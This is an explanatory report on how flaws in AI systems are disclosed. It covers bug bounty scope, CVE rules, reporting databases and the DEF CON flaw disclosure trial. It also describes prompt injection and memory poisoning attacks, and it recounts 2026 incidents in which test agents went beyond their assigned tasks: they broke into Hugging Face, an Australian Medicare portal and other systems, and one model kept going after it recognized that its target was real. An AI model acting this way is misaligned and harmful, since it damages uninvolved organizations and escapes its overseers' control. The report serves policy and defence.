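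A delayed fix can matter more to users than a rejected report. In August 2026, Grok was still leaking users' chats and personal information to attackers, although researchers had told its developer, xAI, about the flaw in June (Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) describes the attack). Also in August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* covered several Copilot flaws that the security company Varonis had reported in December 2025 and Microsoft had taken months to address. One of them let a web page plant lasting instructions in a user's Copilot memory, much as Rehberger had done with ChatGPT two years earlier.

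## How are harmful actions classified when there is no attacker?

In report D, a user asked the email assistant for something ordinary, and it deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete. Unlike most researchers whose reports vendors rejected, this user can't describe what an attacker might do with the flaw.

### Rules built around an attacker

Report D meets only part of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. The deleted files are a loss of availability, which the program counts as a security impact, but nobody exploited anything. The program's rules refer to exploitation, though they don't require the exploiter to be malicious or even human.

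Most bounty programs leave the same gap. Google would probably exclude report D as an alignment issue, so the user could only submit it as product feedback, without a reward.

OpenAI's clause on harmful agent actions, which requires plausible and material harm, comes closer to covering report D. The word "plausible" suggests that a researcher could report the behavior before anyone lost files. "Material" would presumably cover a year of business records but not a few old newsletters. OpenAI's triage team could accept the report under this clause, but it could also reject it for lack of an attacker, so the difference from Google may be small in practice.

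### Could the missing confirmation be the flaw?

A researcher could avoid the problem by reporting the product instead of the model. In this version of report D, the flaw is that the company let the assistant delete files without asking the user to confirm. Anyone can reproduce that by checking whether a confirmation appears, even if the model picks the wrong files only once in a hundred requests. The company can also fix it with one specific change, either adding the confirmation or keeping deleted files where the user can restore them.

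The CVE rules on insecure default settings give this argument some support, but the CVE Program warns that decisions about defaults can be complicated and may cause more disputes than other decisions. CNAs may decline to count a default as a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known. The company could therefore weaken the researcher's case by putting a clear warning in its manual, and the case would weaken further as more people learned that agents sometimes delete things.

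The company's response could settle whether the harmful action counts as a vulnerability. If the company changes a default to address a vulnerability, CNAs should agree that the vulnerability existed. This gives a company that wants to avoid a CVE record a reason to call its new confirmation step a product improvement.

One objection to asking for confirmation is that people use agents to avoid approving every step, and users who see constant requests for approval tend to stop reading them. Confirmation also doesn't improve the assistant's judgment. An assistant that gets the user's permission to "remove duplicates" may still delete the wrong files.

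The design-flaw argument is therefore strongest for actions that a user can't undo, because being asked to confirm is a small inconvenience compared with the possible loss. Even then, a CVE record would describe only the missing confirmation. Another company building on the same model wouldn't learn from it how often the model deletes the wrong files.

### Three cases from 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organizations' systems. People had given the agents tasks, but nobody had meant them to attack those organizations. The cases resemble report D in that respect, but the victims were outsiders rather than the agents' users, and from the victims' point of view the agent was the attacker.

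| Case | Who noticed first | Who told whom | How long the victim waited | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that its agents were probably involved | 7 days after the intrusion ended | Hugging Face's post of July 16 |
| Three organizations, from April | Anthropic | Anthropic began telling them on July 27 | Up to nearly 4 months | Anthropic's post of July 30 |
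| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June 18 | OpenAI | OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on September 10 | 84 days | The prime minister's statement of September 23 |

None of these investigations began with a report from an outside researcher. The victim discovered the intrusion in only one case. In the other two, the intrusion became known because the AI company looked for the problem and then disclosed it.

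### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected and stopped the agents. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and the companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on July 21.

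OpenAI could have acted earlier. Around May 26, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. After another alert on June 27, on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported these and other missed signs after OpenAI published its technical report.

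In early July, OpenAI followed the normal procedure for a vulnerability. It took the server offline, restricted what agents could do, and on July 6 reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that could fix it. OpenAI resumed testing the next day, and the agents soon exploited a different flaw in the same software. The report to JFrog could not address the agents' behavior, and the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't recognized the significance of the agents' communication.

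OpenAI also invited an outside investigation, for which two staff members from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Some joined even though they noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

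The investigation's terms limited what METR could establish. OpenAI set the dates under review and could redact nonpublic information, although METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. It also acknowledged that some decisions about wording and redactions were affected by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its conclusions.

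According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the review covered July 7 to 13. METR says OpenAI's limits started on June 26, but nearly all the transcripts it examined dated from July 7 or later. The investigation therefore provides good evidence about the attack but much less about the signs OpenAI missed in May and June.

The case also complicates the distinction between misbehavior and prompt injection. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the causes of the behavior. An agent that read such a message was following third-party text, as in reports A and B, but the text came from another agent. A triage team could call the sender's behavior an alignment issue and the recipient's response an injection, even though no person had attacked either agent.

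### Anthropic's review

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. By the next day, it had identified six test runs that led to unauthorized access at three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

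The two organizations that Anthropic was able to reach at first had not noticed anything. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and accessed a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another case, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic didn't discover Claude's role until its review.

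Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate may have been much higher in one test, which accounted for four of the six runs, but the overall figure shows that a minimum success rate is poorly suited to this kind of flaw. If a user reported that an agent had once broken into another company, a triage team might run the same task a thousand times without reproducing the break-in. The company with the full logs could confirm the report much more easily.

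### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent in an internal test was researching public medical spending when it broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI discovered this on August 11 while reviewing past activity for misaligned behavior, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It waited 30 days to tell the government. OpenAI explained that it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Anthropic had notified the victims of its incidents three days after identifying them, although its review was much smaller.

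When OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, it treated the matter as a vulnerability in the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released in November at a senator's request. OpenAI emailed about a "security vulnerability" to a mailbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message until a daily check the following afternoon.

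Services Australia then handled the message much as it would handle a researcher's report. Its staff started triage on September 11, began validating the flaw after the weekend, and confirmed it on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

OpenAI wrote in the email that its model had read parts of internal files and created a test file on the server, which showed that this was more than a possible flaw. It also wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The agency needed to find out whether the flaw was real and what the agent had already done. A direct call to the government would have made the second task harder to overlook.

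OpenAI was responsible for only some of the delays. The Australian government's systems had failed to detect the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would examine why. Services Australia also took more than a day to notice the email.

Researchers who use a disclosure mailbox often rely on a safe harbor, but OpenAI's agent had already taken files without permission. According to ITPro, Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

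### What did each label require someone to fix?

All three cases involved ordinary vulnerabilities. JFrog had to patch flaws in Artifactory, one of which received the identifier CVE-2026-66384. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found two flaws in its dataset processor. Services Australia had to repair its portal, and the organizations in Anthropic's cases had to deal with problems such as weak passwords. The usual procedures suit this work because a flaw needs the same repair whether a person or an agent exploited it.

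Anthropic placed most of the blame on the test environment. It called its incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, because it had told Claude there was no internet access when there was. Under this classification, Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment, had to check that tests were isolated and monitor them more closely.

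The explanation is reasonable for runs in which Claude mistook a real system for part of the exercise, but weaker for the four runs with Claude Opus 4.7. In each of those, the model eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning, but this didn't cause it to stop. Better isolation would have protected the victim without changing this behavior. Anthropic acknowledges that the distinction between the two kinds of failure isn't sharp and plans more training after the PyPI incident.

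Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. But the three models faced different situations, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

OpenAI put more emphasis on the model. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. OpenAI planned to change how it trains and audits its models, and to strengthen isolation and monitoring. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had driven most of the attack. This was a much stronger response than a patch, but it was easy for OpenAI because it had never meant to release that model.

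In the Medicare case, OpenAI used different labels for different audiences. Its staff found the breach while looking for misaligned behavior, but its email to Services Australia described a security vulnerability. Both descriptions were accurate. Describing a vulnerability gave the agency something to fix, though fixing it wouldn't make OpenAI's agent less likely to break into another portal.

None of the companies' accounts mentions a CVE identifier for a model's behavior. The main model in the Hugging Face attack wasn't a product, so no customer needed to update it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI sells versions of GPT-5.6, but it had reduced the safeguards for the test, so it could argue that its customers used a different system from the one that misbehaved. That distinction could also exclude the behavior from OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, whose clause on harmful actions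 covers agentic *products*.

This leaves the AI company to decide whether it has fixed the model. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned remedies. METR has since called for investigations that trace misbehavior to its causes in training and assess whether a developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

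### Incidents the public hasn't seen

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 such incidents public. No court has tested these claims. The alleged incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, since an agent might have left its test environment without harming anyone who needed a warning.

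The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. Its complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). If the state's figures are right, there are more than 50 incidents for which outsiders can't check who was affected, whether OpenAI told them, or what it fixed.

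## Where can flaws that are not security bugs be reported?

The vendor is the obvious place to report a flaw like the ones in reports B, C and D because it can change the assistant, but many vendors have no channel for such reports. Some outside organizations accept them, although they can't fix the product.

### How many vendors accept these reports?

Piao and colleagues provide the best measurement of the gap. They took their 264 vendors from lists of AI products that the research firm Gartner maintains for companies that buy software. For each vendor, they looked for a disclosure policy on its website, on the main bounty platforms, through web searches, and in security.txt, a standard file in which websites publish their security contacts. They found no channel for 96 vendors, or 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% ran unpaid VDPs, and the remaining 21 vendors gave only an email address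 or a similar contact.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The sorting is therefore fairly reliable, but the numbers are small when split by type of flaw.

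Vendors agreed most about flaws that resemble conventional security bugs. Nine policies accepted reports of improper access to data, and none excluded them. Ten policies accepted reports of harmful or insecure output, and twelve excluded them. Only one accepted reports of hallucinations, and six excluded them.

Eight vendors applied the impact criterion, excluding AI flaws because the reports show too little impact. Seven said the behavior was to be expected from a language model. This second reason is much broader, because every language model makes mistakes and a vendor could describe almost any of them as expected. The company in report D could use it to reject the report without disputing that the assistant had deleted the user's files.

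Piao and colleagues also examined 320 incidents involving these vendors in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms caused by AI. About 41% of the incidents involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news stories, so it probably overrepresents failures that attract attention. Even so, most of the policies leave out a kind of failure that the public often notices.

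These figures may make vendors look less open than they are. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. The developer of the coding tool Cursor had such a policy and still fixed prompt injection flaws. The study also ends in August 2025, before Google opened its dedicated AI program and OpenAI began paying for some flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities. But both are among the largest vendors, and their changes don't help someone with a complaint about a small company's product.

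Small companies often build their products on a larger company's model. If the email company had done this, the user in report D might not know which company to contact. Piao and colleagues found AI disclosure programs at 48% of the companies that supply models but at only 17% of other AI vendors. The researchers recommend that a company using another developer's model either forward reports to that developer or tell people which model it uses and where to report flaws in it.

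### Platforms and databases that cover many vendors

HackerOne and its competitor Bugcrowd have both added OWASP's list of the ten main risks in language model applications to the categories researchers can choose when submitting a report. Piao and colleagues found 49 vendors that used a platform but had not updated their own policies to address AI. A researcher can file an AI flaw with any of these vendors under a suitable category, but the platform sets the categories, and the vendor may still reject the report as out of scope.

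Other organizations accept reports about any company's system. One is 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI. An outside buyer like 0DIN has less reason than the vendor to deny that a flaw exists. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including 0DIN. The table shows the eight that accept reports about any AI system. An incident is an event that has already caused harm or broken a policy, and a hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to one.

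| Recipient | What it accepts | Required fields | Allows public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18 to 20 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, which tracks attacks on AI systems | Incidents | 15 | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | Yes |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, and incidents that someone has already reported | 9 | Yes |
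| AI Incident Database | All three | 7 | Yes |
| AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies | All three | 9 | Yes |
| OECD's AI incidents monitor | All three | 7 | Yes |

The last three are the most natural places to send report D, because the user has already lost files and nobody attacked the assistant. Report B fits better in the AI Vulnerability Database, which covers performance and ethics problems as well as security ones.

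A listing warns other people but doesn't get the assistant fixed. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) noted in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that ATLAS and the two databases had no process for coordinating disclosure with a vendor and no way for the vendor to respond. This is also unfair to vendors, because a database could publish a misleading report without their side.

The forms often don't ask for details an engineer would need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the product through which the person used it, and the person's location, because laws differ between countries. Anthropic's Claude, for example, may behave differently on its website, through a programming interface and inside Cursor. Most of the 12 reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Only three allow anonymous reports, and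 the lack of anonymity elsewhere could deter an employee who has seen a colleague's AI agent do damage.

### Permission to look for flaws

Researchers who test an AI system may break its terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. Without an account, a banned researcher can't collect more evidence or check a fix.

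The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told the news site CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Testing whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, for instance, isn't security research in the usual sense.

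HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate safe harbor for AI research on January 20, 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorized, to take no legal action over that testing, and to exempt researchers from some restrictions in its terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them over authorized work. According to CyberScoop, the protection covers people who study safety and unexpected behavior.

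Companies choose whether to adopt the safe harbor, which covers only systems they own or control. If the email company adopted it but rented its model from another developer, that developer could still ban a researcher who jailbroke the model. The safe harbor protects researchers who look for flaws, but it does not commit the company to accept what they find.

Vendors' own terms vary. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but only 18% of the others. When HackerOne made its announcement, Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good-faith research as testing done solely to identify a reportable vulnerability. A researcher who wanted to measure how often an assistant deletes the wrong files might not have met that definition.

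### Judging a model by its stated purpose

Bounties for non-security flaws predate ChatGPT. Cattell and colleagues cite Twitter's 2021 bounty on its image-cropping algorithm as an early example of a bias bounty, a program that rewards people for finding unfair or harmful behavior in an algorithm. An attacker gains nothing from a badly cropped photo, so a security program would have had little reason to pay for a report of one. A researcher also has to show a pattern across many photos, because a single photo proves very little about bias.

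Cattell and colleagues propose a process called coordinated flaw disclosure, which would cover any unexpected behavior outside a system's stated intent and scope. The vendor would have to state both in a model card, a document that describes an AI system. "Intent" means what the system is for, with measurable targets where possible. For example, a vendor might promise that its malware detector will wrongly flag no more than one safe file in 1,000. "Scope" means the system's limits, including known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix within the next year.

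A report would go through four steps:

1. The reporter sends the vendor one or more inputs, the outputs that the system should not have produced, and an explanation of how they contradict the card.
2. The vendor checks whether the examples support the claim.
3. The vendor decides whether the problem is in scope and violates the stated intent. It may also ask for more data or reject the report because the evidence is statistically weak.
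4. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel.

The panel could ask the vendor for data to support the rejection, and could examine confidential data without showing them to the reporter. It could also recognize the flaw despite the vendor's objection, which would start the process of addressing it. The vendor would therefore need a reason that outsiders could test, whereas it can label a report "Informative" on HackerOne without one.

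Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter to explain which flaws are worth reporting. Everyone expects a filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email isn't much use. A report that explains an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable, because fixing the flaw may take more than adding examples to the training data. But some mistakes are so bad that the developer considers even one unacceptable.

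Whether report D counts would depend largely on the card. If the card stated that the assistant deletes only the files a user has chosen, a single deletion of any other file could be enough. If it stated only that the assistant carries out most requests correctly, the user would need evidence that such deletions happened more often than the card allowed. Report C would count if the card stated that the assistant refuses requests for weapons instructions, unless it also listed jailbreaks as a known problem.

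This approach doesn't require finding an attacker, which causes so much trouble under security rules. Its weakness is that the vendor writes the card and could reduce the number of reportable flaws by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues note that the sparse card for one model from the French developer Mistral would be inadequate for their process. They suggest that once enough people use a model for some purpose, that use should come into scope even if the vendor never planned for it. They don't set a threshold, so a vendor and a panel could still disagree about when a use has become common.

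Longpre and colleagues' definition is harder for a vendor to avoid because it includes violations of *implicit* policies. If a model deletes a user's files without being asked, that counts as a flaw even if the company never promised anything about deletion.

### The DEF CON trial

Supporters of coordinated flaw disclosure tried it at the DEF CON security conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants prepared 200 reports over two days. They tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a second model that screens requests and answers for harm. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety organization, judged the reports. In AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the panel described its job as playing a company that has to decide whether each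 reported flaw is a problem.

The judges asked whether a problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. The organizers had made contradictions easier to find by writing a card with claims that no model could meet, including that the model supported all the common uses of language models.

Participants had the most trouble with evidence. Most were used to security research, where one working demonstration is enough. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains why that standard doesn't suit a language model. If a model behaves properly 99% of the time, someone trying random prompts will find a failure after about 100 attempts on average. One failure therefore adds nothing to what was already known about the model. According to CSET, the trial required proof that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad output.

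Report B shows how such an argument could work. Suppose the email company's model card claims that 99% of summaries are accurate, and a researcher tests 100 emails containing hidden text. If the claim held for these emails, the chance of at least one false summary would be about 63%, so a single one would be little evidence against the claim. The chance of five or more would be only about 0.3%, so five would be good evidence that the claim fails for emails of this kind, as long as the researcher chose the emails before seeing the results.

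People can make any model look bad if they test it first and then choose which examples to report. The trial's software recorded every prompt and answer so that participants couldn't hide their unsuccessful attempts. When the judges checked some of the data, they found that several reports contradicted their own data.

The judges rejected so many single examples on the first day that they changed the rewards. They raised the main bounty to $500 for a flaw that required a change to the model card and added a $50 bounty for a single interesting prompt. After reviewing all the reports again, they paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Participants could produce jailbreaks in large numbers, so the judges stopped offering the $50 bounty for them at the end of that day.

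The organizers paid $7,400 of the $10,000 available. McGregor and colleagues don't give the number of reports accepted, but $7,400 could have covered at most 14 bounties of $500, so no more than 7% of the reports can have earned the main reward. Lack of time partly explains why so few did. According to an account that AI Village published, one participant had to abandon his fourth report because he had left out the statistics and couldn't count all the prompts before the event ended.

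McGregor and colleagues describe two participants in more detail. A security engineer began by submitting single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. After several conversations with the judges, he gathered broader evidence and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. A policy researcher tested one of the uses that the model card implied and found that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. In two real incidents, lawyers had submitted court documents citing cases that a chatbot had made up, which suggested how much harm such advice could do.

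The judges accepted the policy researcher's report and changed the model card to say that OLMo was not for legal advice. They treated this as a success, and the change does warn companies that might have built a legal product on the model. But OLMo was no safer, and people who never read model cards would get the same bad advice. A vendor that answers reports this way can stop a behavior from counting as a flaw by withdrawing the claim it contradicted.

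The trial gives good evidence that people can learn to write these reports, at least with judges nearby to help them. It gives weaker evidence about whether independent judges can settle disputes with a vendor. Cattell and colleagues had planned for a panel of outside experts, and Longpre and colleagues say that one mediated disputes. McGregor and colleagues mention volunteers who helped participants argue their cases, but they describe the vendor's panel making the decisions. Cattell and Ghosh, who had proposed the idea, also helped assess it as co-authors of the account of the trial.

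### One report for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues address the earlier step of getting a report to everyone who needs it. A researcher who wants to warn several companies about the same flaw has to find and complete a different form for each. If the researcher tells only one company, that company has little incentive to warn its competitors.

Their system, FLARE-AI, has one form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. It builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others and accepts reports of any flaw or incident, whether or not it concerns security. The answers to early questions about harm and bad intent determine which later questions appear, so a user filing report D could skip those about attackers. A third question is about child sexual abuse material. If a user answers yes, FLARE-AI refers them to the proper authorities and doesn't forward the report, because even possessing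 such material can be a crime.

The user can download the finished report or have FLARE-AI send it to developers, government agencies and databases that the user chooses. If the user names the model, the system suggests its developer as a recipient. That would solve the problem of the email assistant whose model comes from another company, if the user knows which model it is.

FLARE-AI passes reports on without judging them, and each recipient applies its own rules and decides whether to answer. Report C could reach OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a single submission, and all three could exclude it as a jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and asked security researchers to try early versions on real flaws, which helped them remove confusing questions. They haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

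### Could vendors handle the reports?

McGregor and colleagues compare judging a flaw report to reviewing a small scientific paper. To manage the work, the judges at DEF CON made quick checks first and sent most reports back at that stage. A large vendor could receive far more than 200 reports, many of them written by AI systems. Google has already stopped accepting some reports about its open-source software because of automated submissions.

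Like journal staff, the judges also needed subject expertise. They had to decide whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and they consulted specialists on legal questions. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a vendor without the experts to judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use. That is sensible for medical or legal advice, but a vendor with a popular product would have a strong commercial reason to ignore the suggestion.

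To limit the number of reports, McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system like Bugcrowd's, which gives more opportunities to people with a good record. This would probably work well for paid research, but it would work badly for report D, whose author is an ordinary user with no record and perhaps only one flaw to ever report. A vendor could avoid this problem by using reputation only to decide who can earn a bounty and accepting unpaid reports from anyone.

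Even with an accepted report, engineers may not know what to change. They may have to retrain the model, alter its design or, as with OLMo, narrow its stated purpose. But some flaws that appear to come from a model have a simpler cause. Judges reviewing reports at DEF CON found that when WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo to refuse but didn't enforce the refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and engineers could correct it without retraining either model. A vendor that rejects every jailbreak report as a known limitation of language models could miss a mistake like this.

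When engineers retrain a model, an old flaw can return in a later version. Cattell and colleagues propose that vendors keep the examples from each accepted report and automatically retest later versions with them. The examples would be useful even if nobody had found a complete fix.

Publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed is risky, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI therefore keeps no copies of reports by default and lets reporters choose the recipients. Each additional recipient still increases the risk of a leak, which is a good reason to send a dangerous jailbreak only to the affected developers. That reason hardly applies to report D, because a warning that an assistant sometimes deletes files gives an attacker very little and could persuade other users to back up theirs.

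By late 2026, the companies had adopted the parts of these proposals that don't require them to accept an outside panel's decision. OpenAI pays for some safety flaws, and HackerOne's customers can adopt its safe harbor for AI research, though HackerOne's announcement didn't name any that had. FLARE-AI is a public demonstration. CERT/CC, MITRE, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on it, and several organizations that helped develop it have committed to connecting their systems to it. If the email company closed report D as expected behavior, the user could submit it to the AI Incident Database, but the company wouldn't have to respond.

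## Who is responsible for the failures that programs exclude?

A bounty's scope is an offer to pay for certain discoveries. If the email company closes report D as out of scope, that means only that it won't pay for this discovery. The company may still fix the assistant, and it may still owe something for the lost files.

The disputes over Antigravity and Claude showed that a company may work on a flaw it won't pay for, or accept a report and leave the flaw unfixed for months.

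Bug bounty rules set terms between a company and the researchers who send it reports. Someone who loses files because of a model's failure may never have read those rules, and what the company legally owes that person depends on their contract and the law. People who label a report "intended behavior" or "known limitation" are deciding how to handle the report, though the labels can sound like decisions about responsibility.

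### One theft, three companies and a user

Suppose the attack in report A succeeds against a real user. One company develops the model and rents it to the email company, which builds the assistant on it. A third company supplies the connector, the software through which the assistant reads and sends the user's mail. The user has turned on automatic approval, so the assistant no longer asks before it sends anything. A stranger's hidden text then makes the assistant forward the mailbox.

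Everyone involved can blame someone else, mostly with arguments that companies already use:

- The email company can say that the model obeyed the stranger and send the report to the model's developer, as Microsoft does with vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models.
- The developer can reply, as NVIDIA does, that the exploitable weakness is in the application around the model.
- The connector's maker can say that its software carried out a valid request from an assistant the user had authorized.
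- The email company can add that the user turned off the approval step, much as Anthropic holds users responsible for what follows from Claude Code's auto-accept mode.

Each of these statements may be true, because the theft needed all four conditions. But accepting all of them leaves the user, who knew the least about the risk, with the loss. Asking what each party could have changed is more useful.

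| Party | What it can change | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model obeys hidden text, and what it tells its customers about this | The permissions that a customer's product gives the model |
| Email company | Permissions, approval steps, logs, and whether to offer automatic approval | How the developer trains the model |
| Connector's maker | Which actions the connector allows, and for which recipients | What the model asks the connector to do |
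| User | Whether to connect the mailbox and turn on automatic approval | Anything inside the products |

In this example, the email company is best placed to prevent the theft. It could automatically approve only messages to people the user already writes to, and ask the user before sending to anyone else. The connector's maker could enforce the same limit for every assistant that uses its software. The developer could reduce the attack's chance of success in every product built on its model, but couldn't guarantee that it would fail in any of them.

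### The case for limiting the damage

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, whose argument supports putting much of this work on the companies that design AI products. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, rejects the kind of comparison with SQL injection that NVIDIA makes.

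A language model can't keep commands apart from users' text as a database can, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it, whoever wrote that text. If a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden an instruction to approve theirs, the model receives the request and the hidden instruction as the same kind of text. Developers can train a model to give priority to its owner's instructions, or mark which passages are data, but they are trying to add a distinction that the technology doesn't have. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

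The proposed alternative is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy." In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix such a program. If they can't fix the model, they should assume an attacker who reaches it can use every tool it controls, and design the product so the company can tolerate the result. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong technology.

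Companies should restrict what the system does mainly with ordinary code, because a persuasive email can't change the rules that code enforces. They should distrust products that claim to stop injection altogether, and filters that look for known malicious phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. They should also log failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack.

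David C also recommends that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't read the user's mailbox or send mail from the user's account, so under this rule the assistant couldn't do either while handling the stranger's email. The attack in report A would then fail even if the model obeyed all the hidden instructions.

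The rule makes an email assistant less useful, because people want one partly so that it can read a stranger's message, look something up in earlier mail and send an answer. It also wouldn't prevent the failure in report B, because the assistant needs no privileges to write a false summary, so the stranger can still deceive the user. A fixed limit on deleting files would also have helped in report D, even though nobody sent any malicious text, because the limit works whatever the reason for the model's mistake.

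### Does this excuse model developers?

One objection is that this argument is too convenient for model developers. If nobody can fix prompt injection, a developer can describe every successful attack as a known limitation and leave its customers to pay for protection. Those customers can't retrain the model, and many are small companies that know much less about it.

David C's argument that the risk will never reach zero doesn't justify this, because the risk can still differ greatly between models. When FireTail tested hidden characters in 2025, some companies' assistants resisted them and others didn't. David C also recommends techniques that make injection harder. A developer that neglected these would expose people to a risk it could have reduced, though not removed.

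The argument also gives developers the job of measuring and publishing how often their models obey hidden text. An email company needs to know the rough rate to decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk. The developer is in the best position to measure this and to say when a new version is worse. If it publishes nothing, its customers have to guess the size of the risk they are designing around.

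The objection has more force against the way programs use the argument. A company that calls injection a limitation that product design must manage should accept reports that the design failed to manage it. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all develop models and sell agents, so each is often its own customer. When GitHub first told Guan that the theft of access keys was a "known issue," it treated a design failure as only a property of the model.

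### Who has to tell the authorities?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of them apply from December 11, 2027, but the duty to report certain problems began on September 11, 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms. That reporting duty falls on the manufacturer, meaning the company that markets the product under its own name. In the example, the email company is the assistant's manufacturer.

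The manufacturer has to report two kinds of event. One is an *actively exploited vulnerability*, for which there must be reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a weakness without the system owner's permission. The other is a *severe incident*, which includes an event that harms the product's ability to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of sensitive or important data. The deadlines are short:

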